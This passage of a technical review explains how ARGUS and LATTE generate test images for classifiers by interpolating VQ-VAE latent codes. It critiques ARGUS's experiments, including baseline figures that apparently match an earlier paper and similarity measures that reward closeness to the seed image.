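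ARGUS uses two methods to avoid mixtures that decode to nonsense. First, its autoencoder only decodes vectors from a learned list, so ARGUS replaces each vector in the mixture with the nearest one on the list before decoding. Second, after pre-training the autoencoder on ordinary images, ARGUS trains it further alongside two discriminators, which push it to decode mixtures into images that look real.

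### An autoencoder with a learned list of codes

The autoencoder is a VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), a design from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. It keeps a list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the codebook, and learns them along with the two networks. When the encoder outputs a vector $z_e(x)$, the quantiser swaps it for the closest entry,

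$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert,$$

and the decoder only ever receives $z_q(x)$.

A single codebook entry would describe a photograph very poorly, so the encoder outputs a grid of vectors and the quantiser replaces each one separately with a codebook entry. For 128 × 128 pixel ImageNet photographs, van den Oord and colleagues used a 32 × 32 grid and a codebook of 512 entries. Each photograph is then stored as 1,024 entry numbers, which take up about a forty-third of the original space. They describe the rebuilt pictures as only slightly blurrier than the originals.

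Picking the nearest entry is a discontinuous step, which complicates training. A tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the picture doesn't change and the encoder gets no signal about how to improve. Van den Oord and colleagues get around this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as though the entry had never replaced that output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the resulting gradients are biased but that the method works anyway.

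With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{VQ}} = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e \rVert^2}_{\text{codebook}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2}_{\text{commitment}},$$

where $e$ is the chosen entry and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The last two terms measure the same distance but move different ends of it. Suppose, with one number in place of a vector, that the encoder outputs 0.8 and the nearest entry is 0.6. The codebook term moves the entry up towards 0.8, and the commitment term moves the encoder's output down towards 0.6. Without the commitment term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the entries can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and saw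 no difference in results anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0.

ARGUS trains with the same three terms. The last two differ only in which end stays fixed, and the ARGUS paper appears to swap their names, but this doesn't change the training.

The paper's more serious mistake is to say that the VQ-VAE has a Gaussian latent space. In van den Oord and colleagues' model, each code is chosen from $K$ entries, and training assumes that all are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler term, which pulls an ordinary VAE's codes towards the centre, then equals $\log K$ whatever the encoder does, so it can be dropped from the loss. The VQ-VAE also adds no random noise to its codes. Without the pull or the noise, there is no particular reason to expect the space between two codes to be usable.

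### What snapping does to a mixture

In an invented example of how mixing and snapping interact, each code has two numbers, and the codebook contains only (1, 0), (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 1). The seed's code is (1, 0) and the anchor's is (0, 1).

| $\lambda$ | Mixed code | Nearest entry | Decoded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | same as the seed |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) | something else |
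| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | same as at 0.3 |
| 0.8 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | same as the anchor |

The result jumps at $\lambda = 0.2$, stays the same until 0.7, then jumps again. So $\lambda$ sets how far the code moves before the snap, but only loosely controls how much the image changes. At 0.1, the tester gets the seed back. At 0.3, the code ends up 0.4 of the way to the anchor after the snap.

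An encoder's output seldom falls exactly on an entry, which changes where the jumps occur. If the seed's vector were (0.85, 0.15), it would still snap to (1, 0), but it would start much closer to the border with the middle entry and cross it at a $\lambda$ of about 0.06.

In a whole image, every position in the grid has its own jumping points. For the 4 and the 9, the two grids may hold much the same vectors along the downstroke, which both digits have, so mixing changes little there. At the gap at the top, the seed's vector might represent blank paper and the anchor's a horizontal stroke. The mixture at that position can stay blank, jump to the stroke, or jump to some third entry that happens to be nearest. Ideally, that third entry would be a half-closed gap, but no term in the VQ-VAE's loss requires it. The codebook and commitment terms only bring entries and encoder outputs together,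 so an entry that lies between two others need not look like something between them.

Snapping can also produce duplicates. Two slightly different 9s used as anchors for the same 4 may give mixtures that snap to the same grid, and the decoder then draws the same test image twice.

Quantising ensures that the decoder can use each vector, but it treats each vector separately and doesn't ensure that they form a realistic image together. A grid of 1,024 positions with 512 possible entries each has $512^{1024}$ arrangements, and hardly any of them are pictures of anything. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) therefore go too far in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, which introduces their follow-up to ARGUS, when they claim that quantising makes all reconstructions "remain on or near the data manifold", meaning the region of codes that correspond to real images. To generate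 new images, van den Oord and colleagues trained a second network, after the autoencoder, to learn which entries occur together, and drew their grids from it, but ARGUS has no such network.

An ARGUS mixture is still much better than a random grid because it starts from a real image's grid and changes part of it. But this advantage comes mainly from keeping $\lambda$ small, and a tester who wants more failures will be tempted to raise it.

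### Why a mixed code can leave the data

In models whose codes really are Gaussian, such as ordinary VAEs and most GANs, mixing goes wrong for a geometric reason. Most of the probability in a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a shell around the origin, as the rare-input bands of CIT4DNN showed. With $d$ numbers in the code, the shell has a radius of about $\sqrt{d}$ and is thin relative to its size. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) points out that a straight line between two points on the shell passes through the nearly empty interior.

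The size of the effect is easy to work out. If the two codes are independent, each number in the mixture has variance $(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2$ instead of 1, so the typical length of the mixture is

$$\lVert z_\lambda \rVert \approx \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

The mixture has about 0.91 times the usual length at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 0.82 at 0.2, and $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.76$ at 0.3. It is shortest at 0.5, with about 0.71 times the usual length.

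Losing a quarter of the length is a large change, because the lengths of ordinary codes hardly vary. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, gives the example of a code with 100 numbers. Nearly all such codes have a length close to 10, and the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations too short. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the length is about 7.6, still more than three standard deviations too short. The standard deviation stays near 0.7 however many numbers the code has, so the gap is wider for codes with more numbers. With 400 numbers, as in SINVAD's MNIST model, a mixture at $\lambda = 0.3$ would be almost seven standard deviations too short. The decoder's training will have included almost no such codes.

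White's remedy is to go round the shell instead of through it. Spherical interpolation, or slerp, replaces the two weights:

$$z_\lambda = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_{\text{anchor}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the codes. Independent high-dimensional codes are nearly at right angles. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the weights are then 0.89 and 0.45 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and the length comes out right. In White's examples from a GAN, the straight-line series has weak images in the middle and the spherical series doesn't. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) describes slerp as the standard method for newer generative models too, but hard to extend to codes that aren't Gaussian. (StyleGAN, the GAN behind the test generator Mimicry, offers a second, learned space to interpolate in.)

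Slerp corrects only the length. White warns that a latent space often has more dimensions than it needs, and so contains "dead zones" that training never reached, some at normal distances from the origin.

The figure of 0.76 applies to Gaussian latent spaces, not to ARGUS, which uses a VQ-VAE. The ARGUS paper describes its latent space as Gaussian, and if it were, straight-line mixing at 0.3 would be a poor choice. But a VQ-VAE has no shell that mixed vectors could leave, and snapping gives every vector the length of some codebook entry. ARGUS has a different problem, which affects autoencoders whether or not their codes are Gaussian.

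*Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or, 2020) shows how mixing the codes of two images can produce an unrealistic picture. Its example is an artificial scene in which a pole casts a shadow on a flat plane, and only the light's height and compass direction change between pictures. Oring and colleagues rendered 576 pictures and trained ordinary autoencoders with codes of two or three numbers, small enough to plot. The codes formed a bent, uneven sheet. A straight line between two codes can leave the sheet and come back, just as a straight tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the Earth. Mixed codes on the sheet decoded to proper shadows, but those off it gave unrealistic pictures because the decoder had not been trained on codes there.

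They add that the pull in an ordinary VAE helps with data that falls into separate groups, such as the ten digits, because it moves the groups close together. For data that varies continuously, the pull makes matters worse by folding the sheet more tightly. ARGUS may face both effects, because it mixes digits from different classes, and slant, thickness and size vary continuously within every class.

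### A critic that looks for traces of mixing

One response is to train the autoencoder on its own mixtures. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* by adding an extra network, the critic, which estimates $\lambda$ from a decoded mixture. The critic can estimate roughly how much of the second image went in if the picture contains a faint ghost of it, but not if the picture looks like an ordinary, unmixed one.

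During training $\lambda$ varies between 0 and 0.5. (Beyond 0.5, the two images just exchange roles.) Writing $\hat{x}_\lambda$ for the decoded mixture, $\hat{x}$ for the plain reconstruction of $x$ and $d$ for the critic, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \big(d(\hat{x}_\lambda) - \lambda\big)^2 + d\big(\gamma x + (1-\gamma)\hat{x}\big)^2,$$

$$L_{\text{autoencoder}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + w\, d(\hat{x}_\lambda)^2.$$

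The first term trains the critic to recover $\lambda$. The second trains it to output 0 for unmixed pictures. Berthelot and colleagues found this second term helpful for stability but not essential. The autoencoder's extra term, with weight $w$, rewards mixtures for which the critic outputs 0, meaning those that show no trace of a second image.

To test whether this worked, they used images for which the correct in-between image was known. Each was a small black-and-white picture of a single line running outwards from the centre, like the hand of a clock. Halfway between a hand at one o'clock and a hand at three, for example, is a hand at two. They scored each autoencoder on whether its in-between images looked like real lines and whether the angle changed steadily from start to finish. The autoencoder with the critic scored best on both.

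The ordinary VAE's result is more instructive for testing. Its in-between images looked like good lines, but their angle changed neither smoothly nor by a short route. So every image along a path can be realistic and still be the wrong image, as happened on the path from 0 to 7 that ran through the 4s.

Berthelot and colleagues also tested the operation that ARGUS relies on. They mixed the encoder outputs of a plain VQ-VAE, replaced the mixture with the nearest codebook entries and decoded the result. The interpolations were poor, and many codebook entries decoded to unrealistic images. On real datasets, where they could only judge by eye, the VQ-VAE seemed to do better with codes of 32 numbers than with 256, and with 256 its training sometimes failed. They suspect that picking the nearest entry may fail in high dimensions. The experiment was modest and used small networks, and ARGUS isn't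 a plain VQ-VAE, but the results mean that the codebook can't be assumed to keep mixtures realistic and that much depends on the discriminators.

### Two discriminators

The closest forerunner of ARGUS's image discriminator is in *On Adversarial Mixup Resynthesis* (Beckham, Honari and colleagues, 2019). They dropped the task of estimating $\lambda$ and used an ordinary GAN discriminator, with decoded mixtures among the generated images. This works for any way of combining two codes, including one they introduced that has no $\lambda$ and takes some parts of the code from one image and the rest from the other.

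ARGUS has one discriminator for images, $D_X$, and a second for latent codes, $D_Z$. In the usual GAN form, their losses are

$$L_{D_X} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_X(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D_X(\hat{x}_{\text{adv}})\big)\big],$$

$$L_{D_Z} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_Z(z_{\text{orig}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D_Z(z_{\text{adv}})\big)\big],$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{adv}}$ is the decoded mixture. Training alternates between improving the discriminators and improving the autoencoder, whose loss in the same form (leaving aside the weights on the terms) is

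$$L = L_{\text{VQ}} - \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_X(\hat{x}_{\text{adv}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_Z(z_{\text{adv}})\big].$$

$L_{\text{VQ}}$ stays in so that the autoencoder doesn't forget how to rebuild ordinary images.

The two discriminators act on different parts of the system. Mixing is fixed arithmetic, so only a change to the encoder can improve the score from $D_Z$. The encoder has to place the codes of all the classes so that a point between the codes of two images lands where real codes are found. The easiest way would be to crowd all the codes together, but the reconstruction term prevents this because the decoder couldn't then tell the images apart.

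Training for good mixtures can change how a latent space is arranged considerably. Berthelot and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on their autoencoders' 256-dimensional codes for images of house numbers. Its accuracy was 22.74% when the autoencoder was trained without the critic and 85.14% with it. On CIFAR-10, with codes of the same size, accuracy rose only from 47.92% to 52.77%. $D_Z$ plausibly has a similar effect in ARGUS, though their critic saw images.

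Snapping doesn't prevent a grid whose entries are all fine individually but don't belong together. $D_X$ can penalise such a grid because it evaluates the finished picture. Of the two discriminators, $D_X$ looks like the more important safeguard against patchwork images, but ARGUS's ablation removed both at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

Neither discriminator takes the seed's class into account. If the seed is a 4 and the autoencoder turns its mixture with a 9 into a clear 9, $D_X$ should give the image a high score, and $D_Z$ should do the same for a code in the middle of the 9s. The reconstruction term doesn't prevent this because it applies to unmixed images. The discriminators may well make ambiguous images rarer, as Berthelot and colleagues' critic would, by giving higher scores to images that clearly belong to one class, but a tester needs that class to be the seed's.

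In a variant by Beckham and colleagues, a classifier is attached to the discriminator, and an added loss penalises a mixture when the classifier's output doesn't match a chosen label. They used a blend of the two images' labels. A test generator could use the seed's label instead, but ARGUS has no such loss. Adding one would also train the generator to avoid images that the attached classifier gets wrong. If that classifier makes the same mistakes as the model under test, the generator would learn to avoid the most useful test inputs.

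Oring and colleagues also object to relying on discriminators, arguing that an adversarial loss alone makes mixtures look real but leaves the latent space prone to mode collapse and to sudden changes along the path. Their method adds two terms. One encodes the decoded mixture again and requires the result to match the original mixed code. This would be useful to a tester because it discourages the decoder from producing the same plausible picture for many different mixtures. The other penalises abrupt changes as $\lambda$ moves, which would conflict with a codebook because a codebook changes in jumps by design.

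### One λ per generator

The ARGUS paper says to generate with the same $\lambda$ used in training, because every mixture given to the discriminators in training was made at that value. If training used 0.2, the encoder has learned to make points a fifth of the way along look like real codes, and the decoder has learned to turn them into good images. Mixtures made at 0.3 fall at points that neither discriminator was trained on. The earlier methods don't have this restriction, because Beckham and colleagues and Oring and colleagues draw $\lambda$ at random from the whole range between 0 and 1 during training, and Berthelot and colleagues draw it from half that range.

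So ARGUS at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 is three generators with separately trained weights. A tester who finds 0.1 too small has to train again to use a larger value. The separate training also makes the settings harder to compare. If the images at 0.3 cause more failures than those at 0.1, most of the difference is presumably due to the greater distance, but some could come from the different autoencoder.

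After training, ARGUS discards both discriminators, whose effect remains in the weights of the encoder, codebook and decoder. In principle, a tester could keep $D_X$ to filter out the images it scores lowest. This might remove few unrealistic images, since the autoencoder was trained to produce images that $D_X$ scores highly.

### Generating without the model under test

ARGUS splits the dataset by label, picks some seeds from each class and some images as anchors, and encodes them all. It then pairs every seed with every anchor from a different class, mixes each pair's codes, snaps the mixture and decodes it into one test image. It doesn't score or select the images, or run a second round of generation.

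ARGUS never queries the model under test during training or generation, and no term in its losses rewards an image for being misclassified. The tester runs the model only on the finished set of images. ARGUS therefore needs less access to the model than "black-box" methods usually do. SINVAD, for example, needs the model's labels at every step of its search for an image that changes the model's answer.

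One test set works for every model trained on the same data, so a team can generate it once and compare ten candidate networks on identical images. This isn't possible when a separate search generates images for each network. A fault in the generator affects all ten networks, so their ranking may be more trustworthy than their individual error rates.

It also makes the ARGUS paper's criticism of CIT4DNN a bit odd. The paper criticizes CIT4DNN for not targeting the model's weaknesses, but ARGUS has no more information about the model than CIT4DNN does. ARGUS relies on a sensible guess that models in general are weak between classes. If the generated set misses a fault that lies elsewhere, such as the red-nosed faces in DeepXplore's example, ARGUS can't detect the miss and change where it searches.

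Ignoring the model has one advantage for the validity of the images. ARGUS doesn't select images by whether they fail, so it doesn't favour badly drawn ones as the gradient search on traffic signs does. But the anchor introduces a different bias, because every image is moved towards another class, the direction in which the seed's label is most likely to become wrong.

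## ARGUS: what its experiments measured

The ARGUS experiments treat the seed's label as correct for every generated image, so any image that has actually turned into the anchor's class raises the error rate. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* reports results for six networks: LeNet4 and LeNet5 on MNIST, VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and VGG19 and ResNet50 on the first 50 classes of ImageNet. For each dataset, the researchers picked ten seeds at random and mixed each with about 30,000 anchors, spread evenly over the other classes.

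That makes 300,000 test images per dataset at each value of $\lambda$, but they come from only ten seeds. All the images made from one seed image of a 4 start from the same strokes, so the error rate is effectively an average over ten pictures. A rate of 44% could mean that every seed fails in 44% of its mixtures, or that four seeds nearly always fail and the other six rarely do. In the second case, drawing ten new seeds could easily shift the rate by 15 percentage points. The paper averages three repeats but doesn't report how much they varied.

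The paper also doesn't mention checking that the model classified the seeds correctly before mixing them. This hardly matters for LeNet5, which gets 98.12% of test images right, but ResNet50 gets only 75.52%. If its ten seeds were typical test images, it would have misclassified two or three of them, and most of the images made from those would count as failures at any $\lambda$.

### Four pixel-based baselines

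The paper compares ARGUS with four older tools that all alter pixels. Three are white-box and try to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates strongly. DeepXplore, described by Pei and colleagues, uses gradients to find images that raise coverage and make similar networks disagree. *DLFuzz* (2018) needs only one network. It makes tiny changes to an image, aimed at chosen units, and counts an error when the network's prediction changes. ADAPT works similarly but learns during the run which units are worth targeting.

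The fourth tool, *DiffChaser* (2019), is black-box and looks for images on which a network and its compressed version disagree, because developers often compress a network to fit it on a phone. The ARGUS researchers ran it on each network and an 8-bit copy, then tested the resulting images on the original network alone. An image that only the copy misclassifies is a success for DiffChaser but doesn't count here, so its error rate of 2.23% on LeNet5 is a weak benchmark. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) adds that DiffChaser needs thousands of queries to find one such image, because its genetic search recombines a large share of its images in every round and runs them through the networks. The search is also ineffective in some cases because its fitness function measures one network's uncertainty rather than how far the two networks differ.

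None of the four methods compared with ARGUS uses a latent space. The comparison omits SINVAD and CIT4DNN, which do, although the ARGUS paper credits CIT4DNN as an inspiration and shares an author with it. The experiments can therefore show at most that interpolation works better than altering pixels.

### The five measures

Two of the measures compare a generated image $x'$ with its seed $x$. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference over all $n$ pixels,

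$$\text{MSE}(x, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

and is zero for identical images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images patch by patch. In its usual form, the score for a patch is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the fraction stable. The image's score is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1.

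The other three measures, which depend on the model's answers, are the error rate, label diversity and success rate. Label diversity is the average number of different wrong labels the model assigns to images from one seed, so it can't exceed nine for digits. Success rate is the share of seeds with at least one reported failure.

| Model | λ | MSE | SSIM | Label diversity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
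| LeNet5 (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 20.9% |
| | 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 31.3% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0066 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 43.8% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.92 | 4.4 | 29.4% |
| | 0.2 | 0.0076 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 40.0% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0148 | 0.66 | 8.9 | 48.0% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.1 | 0.0051 | 0.90 | 18.2 | 36.6% |
| | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.75 | 32.1 | 49.2% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0208 | 0.58 | 41.3 | 62.8% |

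Moving further towards the anchor, by increasing $\lambda$, produces more failures and more kinds of wrong label, but the images look less like their seeds. On LeNet5, the error rate doubles as $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while SSIM falls only from 0.99 to 0.88. Similarity falls much more on ImageNet, where the ARGUS paper says that images can diverge significantly from their originals. The paper suggests a $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3, adjusted to the dataset.

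The paper doesn't give a result for $\lambda = 0$, which would show how often the model fails when ARGUS only encodes a seed and decodes it again. Without that result, readers can't tell how much of the 20.9% at $\lambda = 0.1$ is due to the anchor.

### Where the fourfold gain comes from

The abstract claims an error rate up to four times that of the best baseline. This is the result for one network, VGG19.

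| Model | Best baseline | ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | Ratio at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4 | 18.8% (ADAPT) | 23.5% | 45.6% | 2.4 |
| LeNet5 | 19.6% (ADAPT) | 20.9% | 43.8% | 2.2 |
| VGG16 | 43.8% (ADAPT) | 30.3% | 55.1% | 1.3 |
| ResNet18 | 39.1% (DLFuzz) | 29.4% | 48.0% | 1.2 |
| VGG19 | 14.9% (ADAPT) | 38.1% | 61.4% | 4.1 |
| ResNet50 | 18.0% (ADAPT) | 36.6% | 62.8% | 3.5 |

On VGG16, ARGUS trails ADAPT at 0.1 and at 0.2, where it reaches 40.1%, and overtakes it only at 0.3. On ResNet18, ARGUS roughly matches the best baseline at 0.2. For label diversity on CIFAR-10, ARGUS also passes ADAPT only at 0.3, as ADAPT already reaches about eight of the nine possible wrong labels.

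The best similarity scores and the best error rates come from different values of $\lambda$, and therefore from different generators, because ARGUS must be trained separately for each value. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where the images are closest to their seeds, ARGUS leads on MNIST by between one and five percentage points, which could be due to chance with ten seeds.

ARGUS has a success rate of 100% in every setting, which is a weak result because each seed gets 30,000 tries. If every try had an independent chance $p$ of failing, a seed would count as a success with probability

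$$1 - (1-p)^{30{,}000}.$$

For $p$ = 0.01%, this is already 95%. In the paper's results, DiffChaser also has a 100% success rate on LeNet5, with an error rate about a twentieth of what ARGUS gets at 0.3.

### Success rates that ten seeds can't produce

Some of the baselines' success rates on ImageNet are strange. DiffChaser gets 43.5% on VGG19, but with ten seeds a success rate has to be a multiple of 10%. Averaging three repeats would allow steps of 3.3 points, and 43.5% doesn't fit those either.

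The same number appears in an earlier paper. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *BET*, tested the same four baselines against their own tool, BET, which adds blocks of uniform change to an image's pixels. They used 5,000 seeds per dataset and 30,000 queries per seed. All eight ImageNet success rates that the ARGUS paper gives for its baselines are identical to theirs:

| Baseline | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
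|---|---|---|
| DiffChaser | 43.5% | 72.4% |
| ADAPT | 100% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 92.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepXplore | 40.2% | 62.4% |

Several error rates also match. Wang and colleagues report an average of 13,131.4 failures per seed for ADAPT on VGG16, and dividing this by 30,000 gives 43.77%, the error rate in the ARGUS paper. The same division matches the ARGUS paper's error rates to within 0.01 percentage points for all three white-box baselines on both CIFAR-10 networks, and for ADAPT on ResNet50.

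The ARGUS paper says that its researchers ran the baselines themselves and doesn't mention taking any figures from Wang and colleagues. But it's hard to see how ten seeds could reproduce so many results from 5,000, so these cells most likely come from the earlier tables. The figures may also have been wrong in those tables. Wang and colleagues print six of the eight success rates again as the share of failures that disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers, so one of the two tables probably contains a mistake.

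The fourfold gain is based on a figure of 14.92% for ADAPT on VGG19, but the earlier count works out to 10.5%, which would make ARGUS's lead larger.

If the other figures come from Wang and colleagues, the comparison on colour images has a serious flaw. Wang and colleagues let no tool change any pixel by more than 13 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, so the MSE can't exceed $(13/255)^2 \approx 0.0026$ when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. But the ARGUS paper gives its baselines MSEs of 0.0168 and above. The baselines' similarity scores would then come from much more heavily altered images than their error rates do. Under the 13-step limit, every baseline would have a lower MSE on colour images than ARGUS has at any $\lambda$, assuming that ARGUS uses the same 0-to-1 scale.

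BET would also have been a stronger baseline than any of the four. The ARGUS paper leaves it out because BET's code isn't public, but BET's published counts give error rates of 54.2% on VGG16 and 47.6% on ResNet18, almost the same as ARGUS at 0.3. On the two ImageNet networks, BET reaches about 24%, well below ARGUS. This comparison is rough because the papers use different seeds and trained networks.

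ADAPT's MNIST results are also uncertain because another paper reports much lower ones. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) ran ADAPT on 100 correctly classified digits, with 10,000 changes per digit. It found a failure for 21% of the digits on LeNet4 and 24% on LeNet5, whereas the ARGUS paper, which Duan and Yang also co-wrote, reports 100% for both. The smaller number of changes per digit may explain part of the gap, but a gap this wide suggests that the two experiments used different settings for ADAPT.

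### Taking ARGUS apart

The researchers compared ARGUS with two reduced versions of itself on ResNet18 at $\lambda = 0.2$, a comparison that doesn't depend on the baselines. One version replaces the quantised autoencoder with a standard VAE, and the other omits both discriminators.

| Version | MSE | SSIM | Label diversity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARGUS | 0.0076 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 40.0% |
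| Without the quantiser | 0.0243 | 0.66 | 6.0 | 32.3% |
| Without the discriminators | 0.0301 | 0.70 | 6.1 | 36.9% |

Both parts clearly help to keep the images close to their seeds. This result is more convincing because the full version also has the highest error rate. When $\lambda$ varies, ARGUS finds more failures only by moving further from the seed, but the full version finds more than the versions missing a part while staying closer.

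Interpolation accounts for most of the failures. Removing the discriminators lowers the error rate by only three points and doesn't change label diversity. The ARGUS paper also attributes label diversity mainly to the interpolation and the choice of $\lambda$.

The discriminators are meant to make mixtures look like real data, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do, because none of the table's columns measures this. A discriminator that made every image more like a typical CIFAR-10 photograph but less like its seed would look harmful in the table.

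### Ten raters

The researchers also asked ten students (two undergraduates, three master's students and five PhD students) to judge images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took one seed per class from each dataset, and for each seed they took one image from each of seven generators (ARGUS at its three settings and the four baselines). Each student saw all 140 generated images, ranked the seven images for each seed from most to least similar to it, and scored each image from 1 ("Poor") to 4 ("Excellent"). The researchers expected this to take about 20 minutes, or under nine seconds per image.

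ARGUS at 0.1 came first on both datasets and 0.2 came second. Even at 0.3, the average score was above 3 ("Good"), whereas the baselines mostly averaged below 2. The scores are better evidence than the ranks because if ARGUS's three versions take the top three places, the baselines must have an average rank of 5.5, however slight the visible differences are.

It's plausible that people think a decoded mixture looks more like its seed than a picture covered in pixel noise does. But the study drew its images at random from everything ARGUS generated, so the model probably classified many of them correctly. At $\lambda = 0.3$ on MNIST, fewer than half of the ten images would be reported failures if the sample was typical. Testers care particularly about the quality of the failures, which could well look worse than the other images.

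The paper says it left out ImageNet because the many fine distinctions between classes, such as breeds of dog, would make the task too demanding. Raters would need to know those distinctions to name a breed, but they only had to say which pictures looked most like another picture. They never had to say what a generated image showed.

### Similar to the seed, but is it real?

The ARGUS paper aims to make inputs that are realistic "relative to a target dataset". The main objection to its claims about realism is that MSE, SSIM and the raters' task all measure how close an image is to its own seed. A generator that returned a seed image of a cat unchanged would score perfectly on all three, while a new photograph of a different cat would score badly even if it were as realistic as any image in CIFAR-10.

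An image can also have a low MSE without looking like real data. Suppose a 4 and a 9 differ in 15% of their pixels, with one black where the other is white. Mixing 10% of the 9 into the 4 pixel by pixel changes each of those pixels by 0.1, which gives an MSE of 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015. ARGUS gets about the same MSE on LeNet5 at 0.1, but the mixed image is a 4 with a faint 9 over it, unlike any real MNIST digit.

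A good score also doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its class. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so an MSE of 0.0066, the LeNet5 average at $\lambda = 0.3$, corresponds to about five pixels switching from black to white. Five pixels in the right place could close the top of a narrow 4 and make it look like a 9. The same MSE spread over the whole image as faint grey noise would leave the 4 readable.

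Label diversity makes the problem harder to see because it looks like evidence of many different faults. ARGUS mixes each seed with anchors from every other class. If the images turned into their anchors' classes, a flawless digit classifier would give all nine other labels, and the method would get the maximum diversity score. The paper doesn't report how often the model's wrong answer is the anchor's class or what people see in those images, both of which would be useful to know.

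ARGUS's results can be defended on the grounds that the seed is a real image with a known label, so an image close enough to it must also be realistic and have the same label. This is a good argument at $\lambda = 0.1$ on MNIST, where the average change is equivalent to about one pixel switching from black to white. It's difficult to turn a 4 into a 9 with a change that small, so most of LeNet5's failures at 0.1 are probably real mistakes. However, the average covers all the images. If the fifth that failed accounted for nearly all of the change, each would differ from its seed by the equivalent of four or five pixels, which could be enough to change the digit.

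The argument gets weaker as $\lambda$ rises, and the headline error rates come from $\lambda = 0.3$. On ResNet50, the images at that setting have an SSIM of 0.58, so their closeness to the seed gives the argument little support. The same argument also justifies attacks with tiny perturbations. If ARGUS has to rely on it, the method is testing robustness close to the seed, which weakens the paper's claim that it finds varied, realistic failures.

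The discriminators also compare mixtures with real data during training, which is a reason to hope the images are in-distribution. But the paper doesn't report how well the finished images fool a discriminator, let alone a newly trained one. Retraining with generated images raised test accuracy, which is indirect evidence that the labels weren't mostly wrong.

Duan and Yang's later paper with Che handles both problems more carefully. Besides similarity to the seed, they measure the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses features from a pretrained network to compare the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones. They also say that a changed prediction violates "decision-stability" but isn't necessarily wrong. By that definition, a model that correctly answers "9" once a 4 has become a 9 still counts as unstable, so a developer would have to look at the image before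 trying to fix anything.

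## LATTE: the same move without discriminators

LATTE moves a seed towards images of other classes much as ARGUS does, but its autoencoder has only been trained to reconstruct ordinary images. Duan and colleagues pre-train a VQ-VAE and then immediately use it to generate test inputs. The paper doesn't mention discriminators. The same three researchers wrote both papers, but the LATTE paper doesn't cite ARGUS among its 50 references or include it as a baseline.

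That leaves no direct test of the discriminators' effect. The closest evidence is the ablation in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, because ARGUS without its discriminators is roughly LATTE. On ResNet18, removing them roughly quadrupled the average squared difference between an image and its seed and slightly lowered the error rate. That result suggests LATTE's images would differ much more from their seeds than ARGUS's images do, and cause slightly fewer failures.

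### One step towards each anchor

To choose anchors for a seed, LATTE picks a random class other than the seed's, then a random image from that class, and repeats until it has enough. Each class therefore supplies about the same number of anchors, however many images it contains. With 10,000 anchors per seed, that is about 1,100 from each of the nine other digits, or about ten from each of the 999 other ImageNet classes.

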